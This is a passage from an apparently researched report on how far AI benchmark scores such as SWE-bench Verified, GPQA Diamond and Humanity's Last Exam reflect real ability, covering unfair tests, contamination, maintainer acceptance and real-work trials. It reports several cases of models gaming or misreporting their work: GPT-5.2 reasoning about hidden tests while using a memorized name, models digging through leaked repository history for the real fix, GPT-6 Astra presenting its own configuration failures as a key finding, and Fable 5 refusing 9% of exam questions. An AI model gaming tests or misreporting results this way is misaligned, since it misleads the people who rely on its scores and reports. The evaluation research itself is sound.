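| Claude Opus 5, run by Vals AI | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

Luck alone can't explain these results. Even if a model had a 50% chance of meeting each hidden requirement by accident, it would pass about 41 of the 82 tasks, give or take 9. Opus 5 passed at least 62, and its score is an average over five runs.

Educated guesses are more plausible. The test code imports `get_annotation` on the same line as `get_visibility`, so a model that copies the project's naming style has a fair chance of picking the right name. OpenAI accepts that some models might do this. A model could also pass the SymPy tests by making `nthroot_mod` work for all values of p without being asked.

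The auditors may also have counted some hard tasks as impossible. Brand and Denain looked for faulty tasks in June 2025 and found fewer. The five best systems on the leaderboard at the time all failed the same 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of those 85 and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. The estimate rises to 10% if the rate is the same among tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. They put the overall share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%, which implies a maximum score between 90% and 95%.

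They also describe how strictly they judged the tasks. One of their 14 invalid tasks has an issue that mentions only negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. A careful programmer would probably handle both. If the engineers in OpenAI's audit applied a similar standard, some of their 82 tasks are unfair but solvable. Epoch AI has since become more critical of the benchmark, and its SWE-bench Verified page is now labeled "Flawed".

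METR (2026) found even less evidence of unfair tests. It showed project maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the automated tests had rejected. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%, and METR notes that it did not choose the patches at random.

More importantly, METR's check and OpenAI's audit measure different things. METR counted a test's rejection of a patch as wrong only if the maintainer would have merged the patch, and these maintainers approved just 68% of the original human fixes. Rejecting a patch that fixed the bug with clumsy code would therefore not count as wrong, and neither would rejecting an incorrect patch on a task with unfair tests. METR's result suggests that unfair tests were not the main reason agents in 2024 and 2025 failed to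 produce mergeable patches, but it is much weaker evidence about how many tasks have unfair tests.

Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the issue or the patch. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* identifies two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy in which correct patches fail because the test environment is set up incorrectly. Some tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, occasionally fail because an outside website doesn't respond. Testers can fix these problems, so the highest achievable score depends partly on who runs the benchmark.

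Models most likely score above 84% because the audit included tasks that are unfair but not impossible, and newer models solved many of them by anticipating what a project's developers would do or by remembering what they did. Separate results for the 82 tasks would help distinguish anticipation from memory, especially alongside results from engineers who had never seen the fixes, but nobody seems to have published such a breakdown.

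If the 82 tasks can't be solved from the issue alone, a team of engineers new to these projects couldn't score above 84% either. The human baseline implied by Stanford HAI's numbers, about 82%, would then be close to the highest score such a team could get, and most of the models' 2026 lead over it would come from tasks that no newcomer could fairly solve.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Tests can also be too weak, which raises scores by letting wrong patches pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. This makes wrong patches more likely to pass, because a patch can break a feature tested in other files without failing.

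Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to find out how often wrong patches pass the benchmark's tests. They collected the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 and wrote tougher tests in two stages, mostly with GPT-5. They first traced which lines of code depend on the lines changed by the gold patch, and added tests for any that the existing tests never ran. Then they had the model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch those.

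The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, almost 20%. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The average system lost 14.6 points, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Of these, 47 had incorrect logic, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed less common ones.

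An earlier project, UTBoost, also used a language model to write extra tests, but they rejected only 105 of the same patches and lowered the average score by 0.7 points. Weak tests could therefore be inflating scores by anywhere from under one point to almost 15, depending on which project's new tests are right.

New tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch, a fault OpenAI calls "too narrow". They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. If the 53 tasks are left with only their original tests, 1,683 patches are rejected and the average loss is 11.2 points.

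Their main example is also open to debate. One Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch first converts the password to text, in case it was entered as a number. The original test tried only text passwords, so it passed 25 patches that lacked the conversion and would crash on a numeric password. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's engineers might have called the new test too wide. A programmer who knows Django would probably side with Yu and colleagues, but one who had only the issue to go on might find the new test unfair.

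Yu and colleagues didn't test any models from 2026, so their results can't be used to correct a score of 96%. The results also can't show how people would do under stricter tests, because the gold patches again had to pass every new test.

### How answers get into a model

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a test's questions or answers during training. It is hard to avoid for SWE-bench Verified because the projects' code, issues, fixes and release notes are all public, and AI companies train their models on such material. Brand and Denain point out that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so most of the fixes have been online for years. A model can learn a fix without training on the benchmark itself. For instance, every recent copy of Django contains the corrected username check.

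OpenAI first suspected its own models of having been exposed to leaked answers because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One of them, `django-14725`, asks for a way to let web forms edit existing records without creating new ones. Its hidden tests expect a setting called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't require.

GPT-5.2 used the right name. In its chain of thought (the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers), it wrote that Django had added a setting called `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2, that the code it was given might be slightly older, and that it would add the setting itself. It also wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The setting did first appear in version 4.1. The model had apparently learned about it from Django's release notes, and this helped it pass a test that the issue alone did not give it enough information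 to pass.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 interrogate three models about every task in the benchmark. The models were GPT-5.2 in its chat version, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The procedure had several steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change its questions and its general instructions, and even write the first words of the other model's reply.
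3. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had come out, and graded the contamination on a scale from none to strong.
4. GPT-5 adjusted its approach and tried again.
5. For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer itself. OpenAI's staff then read the examples they published.

All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. It published one example from each model, and some are more convincing than others.

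Given only the identifier of the username task from the first section, `django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash produced both corrected patterns and the line numbers of the change. The details suggest that it had memorized the fix rather than the bug report. Its patterns start with `^`, as in the gold patch, rather than the `\A` Grosse had suggested. Its supposed quotation of the report is a paraphrase containing the final pattern instead of Grosse's.

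GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the right file, the right function and the condition `if username is None or password is None`, which matches the gold patch word for word. The hint hadn't mentioned passwords. Although OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, GPT-5.2 remembered the condition but put it a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field, so its version would reject some valid logins.

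Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But the gold patch only deletes code, and the quoted lines are the ones it deletes. They were in the repository before the fix, so a model taking the test would see them anyway. The example shows that Opus 4.5 knew Astropy's code very well, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew the fix.

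### How much recall helps

Recalling a fix proves that the model saw it in training, but not that the model needed it to solve the task. Many of the fixes are a few lines long, and a model that can recite one might also be able to work it out. The models also got far more help under questioning than they get in the test, because GPT-5 had the answer and kept changing its questions until a model revealed something. OpenAI reports evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure for the effect.

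The rise in scores is even harder to attribute to recall. Every task was public by October 2023, so 2024 models could have trained on them too. Contamination can explain why a 2026 model beats a 2025 model only if the newer model trained on more of the material or memorized it better.

Some evidence suggests that the newest record-holders have memorized more code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build 186 whole programs from written specifications, each based on a public project. It measured how much of the generated code matched the original by counting shared runs of 12 tokens. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded a 50% match on 24 to 30 programs, and the highest match was 98%, by Fable 5. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. These results show that the three Claude models can reproduce a lot of public code from memory, but they don't show that the models did so on SWE-bench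 Verified, which tests repairs to existing code.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured both recall and its effect on scores. To test recall, human experts gave each model the task identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed more in stages, without giving it access to the repository. After each stage, they checked whether its answer contained task-specific details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model tested showed such knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

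To test the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the code. They rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Translation software converted the model's commands back to the real names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

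| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Gemini's loss would probably be smaller on the full benchmark, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers.

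Of the individual changes, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6 to 7 points on its own. Rewriting the issue made no difference to two models and lowered the third's score by 2 points. This suggests that the models benefited more from knowing codebases such as Django or SymPy than from recognising a particular test question. Most of the extra steps they took in the disguised code were searching and reading. On one Django task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

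But a disguise might simply make code harder for people and models to read, because a name like `LedgerSuite` has no obvious connection to database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks created after its release, which it can't have memorised. It scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise. That supports their view, though not strongly. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be only four or five of the 19 it solved, and chance could hide a difference that small.

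GPT-5.4 mini also scores about 30 points lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may be harder, so this gap doesn't measure the size of the contamination effect. Brand and Denain mention that SWE-bench Multimodal had earlier reported the opposite pattern, with a model doing better on issues from after its training data ended, though the sample was small and those issues may have been easier.

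Familiarity with the code probably added several points to the SWE-bench Verified scores of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, and more for some than for others. They didn't test any of the models that set records in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the strongest of the four, lost the least, which could mean that more capable models depend less on familiarity, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

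It is also debatable whether familiarity should count as cheating. A developer who has worked on Django for years knows its file layout and release notes, and employers pay for that knowledge. Familiarity becomes a problem when people use the score to predict how a model will do on a company's private code, or to compare the model with engineers who have never seen the project.

Answers can also leak during the test itself. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that the public version of SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark OpenAI now recommends, left each project's later history in the test environment, where a model could look up the real fix. After the researchers removed that history, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3. These three models had sometimes looked through the history while exploring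 a project. The other models' scores hardly changed.

### Scores without the suspect tasks

Anthropic, whose models set all the SWE-bench Verified records of 2026, has responded to these concerns by checking its models' patches for signs of memorization and rescoring without the suspect tasks. In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, it acknowledges that these checks flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. It reports that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6, almost 7 points on the full SWE-bench Verified, holds when all the flagged problems are excluded.

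The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic checked SWE-bench results for memorised answers. A Claude model estimated the probability that the model that wrote each patch had memorised the fix. It looked for code or distinctive comments that matched the original word for word, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler automatic check looked for copied comments. If either method flagged a task for any of the models being compared, Anthropic dropped the task for all of them. It then repeated the comparison with stricter and looser cut-offs. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of that part of the card, the SWE-bench results hold at every cut-off.

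This is good evidence against the simplest version of the leak theory, that Mythos Preview gained 13 points by reproducing memorized patches. If it had, its lead over Opus 4.6 should have shrunk as Anthropic removed more of the suspicious tasks.

The screen is less effective against subtler kinds of memorization. On `django-14725`, GPT-5.2 used a memorized name but wrote its own code around it. A check for copied code and comments could easily miss that, and a memorized name is what a model needs to pass an overly narrow test. Anthropic's comparison is also between its own models. It supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, but not that either would score as high on unfamiliar code or has passed a human baseline.

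To estimate memorisation on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without web access or time to reason, so that it had to answer mostly from memory. It got 24.0% right, but some of those answers came after long passages of what looked like real deduction. Counting only short responses, 15.1% were right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With its tools, the model scored 86.9%. Anthropic left another test, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

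A similar check would work for SWE-bench Verified. A model that writes a passing patch from the issue alone, without opening the repository, must know the code from memory. The share of tasks it solves this way would roughly show how many it can do without investigating the code.

### Wrong answers in science tests

The official answers to science questions can also be wrong. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a review by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research. The review used human experts and AI, and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The exam's developers then checked a similar group of questions and put the figure at 18%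 to 25%, depending on how strictly they counted disagreements between experts.

The Decoder attributes the errors to rushed checking, since reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer completely. The developers probably made this worse by looking for questions that the leading models got wrong. If the official answer is mistaken, a correct response is marked wrong, so faulty questions were more likely to be selected than sound ones of the same difficulty.

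With 29% of the answers wrong, a chemist or biologist who knew everything would score only about 71% on those questions. A lower score could reflect either ignorance or disagreement with the faulty answer key. A model could score well above 71% only by reproducing the question writers' mistakes. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of checked questions, which avoids most of this problem.

GPQA Diamond should have far fewer errors because its creators used independent experts' answers to choose the questions, and the available estimates support this. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, new experts rechecked all 198 questions. The researchers marked seven as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question's writer. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt.

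*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to look for errors in benchmark answer keys, based on how models of different strength respond to each question. The key may be wrong if weak models answer roughly at random while strong models agree on an option it marks as incorrect. The method flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered. But the same pattern appears when a wrong option is tempting enough to fool strong models, and GPQA's writers intended the wrong options to be tempting. The study treats all the official answers as correct because people outside the field can't reliably judge them, so the six flagged questions are only possible errors.

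If seven of the 198 questions are unreliable, the practical maximum is 191 correct answers, or 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached it, scoring 96.0% in OpenAI's own run and 96.3% in Artificial Analysis's. Scores could still rise slightly if models answer faulty questions "correctly" by guessing or by predicting the question writer's mistake, but that would be almost no evidence of greater scientific ability.

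Removing the seven faulty questions would make very little difference to the comparison with experts. GPT-6 Astra's score would be between 95.8% and 99.5%, depending on how many of them it got right. The baseline for GPQA's own validators, now 81.2%, would be between 80.5% and 82.4%, since at least one of the two experts had agreed with each official answer. The experts recruited by OpenAI, who scored 69.7%, would reach 72.3% at most. In the least favourable case, the model would still be 13 points ahead of the higher baseline.

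## What a passing score says about real work

A project might still reject a patch that passes fair tests. Tests check how the software behaves, while a maintainer also has to read the new code and keep it working for years. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### What the maintainers accepted

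METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models passed about the same share of these as of the full set. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers saw 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. METR used the failed patches to look for good fixes that the tests had wrongly rejected. It found almost none, so it assumed that maintainers would turn down any patch that failed the tests.

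The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, using private copies of each project in its historical state, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, which maintainers usually expect with a fix. That helped the models, which had not been asked to write tests.

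The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had originally merged all 47. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the last few details of a patch, and METR didn't want to count that disagreement against the models. It therefore divided the models' acceptance rate by that of the gold patches:

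adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted AI patch / share of gold patches accepted

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept its patch on 34. Maintainers accept only 68% of gold patches, so the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%. All gold patches pass the tests, so the automated score stays at 60%. The gap between the two scores is then 10 points, compared with 26 before the adjustment.

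Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and wrote an acceptable patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, but the adjusted averages put that share at a little over 40%.

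METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 gold patches and has a standard error of almost 7 points. If the true acceptance rate for gold patches were anywhere from 54% to 82%, the gap would still be between 16 and 30 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large pytest gap could reflect a strict reviewer as easily as a strict project.

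The maintainers might also have recognised some gold patches, which had been in their projects for years, and so been more likely to accept them. That would make the gap look larger than it is.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was code quality, which covers wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and others didn't properly fix the issue, even though they passed the tests. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and found the same weakness in the original ones.

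The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working. Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code passed the tests and had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR rated its code quality as substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

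### Whether the gap is growing

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5). The 95% range is about −1 to 20, so it includes no difference. The result also depends on which data are included. With only the models METR counts as leaders at their release, which leaves out GPT-5, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

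Another reason not to read much into the 9.6 points is that a gap in points tends to widen when both rates rise. The number of passing patches rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Sonnet 4.5, about 15 months later. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model (58% after adjustment), acceptance would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which is slightly more than METR measured. The data are therefore compatible with patches getting no worse, or even slightly better.

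*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from METR's acceptance rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its evidence is that a flat line predicts the rates better than a rising one, with a Brier score (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. The conclusion seems too strong for a data set of five models, in which one weak result like GPT-5's can flatten the line. Acceptance is also a yes-or-no measure, so it does not show the progress that Opus 4 made from failing patches to working but untidy ones.

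METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, before scores jumped in 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the study with a newer model.

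### Whole projects in late 2026

More recent tests give models larger pieces of paid work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports a small trial from February 2026 in which a researcher gave AI agents three tasks that people had done at Epoch. The agents failed all three.

In October, Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Graders used a list of the requirements Epoch sets for its own staff.

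Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met the most requirements, at 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would send back or rewrite every piece of that work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other requirements it met.

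Epoch AI tested six models again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the index Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

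"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch AI had already removed a task that a model could do. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the October test after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will always fail the ones that are left.

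The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they consider the AI's at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best rate at 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5's rate at 15.8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

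Four models have scores on both the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, at Vals AI | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 15.8% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so a higher score on the bug-fixing test did go together with more useful work elsewhere. But Fable 5 fixed 19 out of 20 bugs and matched the professional on fewer than one project in six. Some of the rise in the right-hand column also comes from the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety used for the three newer models.

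The human reference in the Remote Labor Index has the same problem as the one in SWE-bench Verified. The professional's own work is the standard, so it passes by definition, as a gold patch does. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short on some projects, but nobody seems to have measured how many. With a rate of 41.3%, the model could therefore be more than 41% of the way to the human level.

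Scores also depend heavily on how strictly a test counts success. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on long office projects with conflicting client requests and thousands of disorganised files. Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is just as strict, but each task is one small change, so there is much less to get wrong.

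There is little evidence on how well models program on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies' own software, such as billing and tax calculations, that models can't have seen in training. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, whereas its predecessor had scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. The lower score may simply reflect harder tasks, and a different choice of ten tasks could have moved it by ten points or more.

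### Programmers' output

Two studies from 2026 looked at what programmers produced once they had AI. That output reflects everything that happens after a model writes a patch.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were apparently no more likely to cause serious trouble. This is good evidence that large amounts of AI-written code can get past real reviewers, and it goes against a simple reading of METR's results. But the developers knew that management wanted more output, and they could have submitted more pull requests simply by making each one smaller. The reversal rate is also a poor measure of untidy code, the mildest complaint from METR's maintainers,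 because companies rarely reverse a change for being untidy.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also counted finished products. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. With activity up so much more than releases, most of the extra code either went into the same number of products or never reached users. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, so a model that writes perfect patches would speed up only one step towards a release.

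These results are still a clear change from early 2025, when METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The best models of that time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Judging by those scores alone, AI should already have been saving developers a lot of time.

### Science outside the exam

GPQA Diamond consists of questions whose answers experts already know. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can also predict results that scientists haven't published yet. Its test, CUSP, is based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields. The questions cover whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of several approaches will make it possible, how one might achieve it, and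 when it will become public. To see whether a model could predict an advance, the researchers looked at those that came after its training data ended.

The six models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.4 was by far the best at picking the right approach from a list, choosing correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No model got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

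One example concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. The question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show in mice that a certain type of these drugs strengthens morphine's pain relief without worsening its side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4's answer was no, because such a specific finding seemed unlikely. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029. The result came out in December 2025. On average, all six models predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and three years for GPT-4o.

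So a model can do very well on science questions and badly on these. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.4, held the GPQA Diamond record for a time. But it isn't clear that the yes-or-no questions measure foresight. GPT-5.4 also got only about 50% right on advances that were public before its training data ended, which it could in principle have known about. Wu and colleagues made the "no" cases by altering a detail of a real finding, and that detail may be one that no expert could predict or would remember. The models' poor answers about dates are more convincing evidence of a blind spot, because all the models made the same kind of mistake.

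CUSP also can't show how well the leading models of December 2026 forecast, because the newest of the six models it tested, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026.

The other science study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by a different Hong and colleagues, is a randomised trial in a real laboratory. It tested whether AI models helped 153 novices complete a core set of biology tasks. AI assistance made no significant difference to completion.

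That contrasts sharply with written tests from the same period, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 beat most of the virologists. But a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, and then carry out the advice by hand. In a written test, the problem is already identified and described in the question, and no one has to carry out the answer.

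The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real difference of up to about 16 percentage points if about half of the participants had AI help, depending on how many people finished the tasks. It tested models from mid-2025, so it is also weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models available at the end of 2026.

### Too high, or too early

These results could mean that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are, or that models reach the same level in real work some months after they reach it on benchmarks.

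METR's data allow a rough estimate of the delay. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 8 minutes when maintainers judged its work. Under the automated tests, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months earlier, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months before Sonnet 4.5, had one of 31 minutes. Progress as judged by maintainers therefore lagged behind progress on the tests by somewhere between seven and 15 months. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

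The delay is longer on the Remote Labor Index. The best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 41% in the autumn of 2024, and the best automation rate on the index reached that level about two years later. The index's projects are much bigger than SWE-bench's bug fixes, so part of the delay comes from the size of the work rather than from how realistic either test is.

The rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is the best evidence for the second reading. If high benchmark scores had come only from leaked answers and training for the test, there would be no reason to expect such rapid improvement on freelance work too. However, developers now report the index when they release a model, which gives them a reason to train for it, so its scores could also come to overstate what models can do.

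A fixed delay doesn't explain everything, though. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's benchmark index but 17 points apart on its office tasks, and GPT-5 passed as many tests as its rivals but wrote worse code. Waiting doesn't help someone choose between two models with equal scores. Better models may not close the gap between coding activity and software releases either, since much of it seems to come from work that people still do.

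For well-defined tasks, the second reading fits better, with a delay of around one to two years rather than a few months. METR could test this by repeating its review with Claude Opus 5, which scores 96%. If maintainers still accepted only 58% of passing patches after adjustment, the model's adjusted acceptance rate would be about 56%, and the tests would overstate its usefulness by more points than in 2025. If the 2025 scores were just early, the adjusted acceptance rate should be much closer to 96%.

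## Designing evaluations when tests saturate quickly

On both SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, AI models went from low scores to above 90% in about two years. Test designers have responded with harder questions, larger tasks, unpublished problems, human testing from the start, and scales that combine many benchmarks. Most of these fix a fault in the older tests, but few have stayed difficult for long.

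### Harder questions

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of specialist questions whose answer key contains many errors, was certain to start with low scores because its creators looked for questions that the leading models got wrong. The best models scored under 10% in early 2025 and 38.3% about a year later, and they passed 50% in 2026. The table combines figures from R&D World (2026) and the software company Vellum, both of which copied them from the developers' own reports.

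| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Without tools, the best score rose by about four points between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.1 around the start of September. With tools such as web search, it rose by only 0.3 points, well within the sampling error for an exam of 2,500 questions. Newer models seem able to answer more of the questions that older ones needed tools for, but the best score with tools has stayed at around 65%.

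Wrong official answers may be part of the reason. Reviewers found that between 18% and 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or disputed. If the other subjects were just as bad, the highest attainable score would be between 71% and 82%, and a score of 65% would be much closer to the maximum than it looks. Nobody seems to have checked the other subjects as thoroughly, so this is a guess.

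Refusals also affect the score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent run by Artificial Analysis while refusing to answer 9% of the questions. If Artificial Analysis marked the refusals as wrong, the model correctly answered 58% of the questions it attempted, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. The five-point difference would then reflect Anthropic's safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge.

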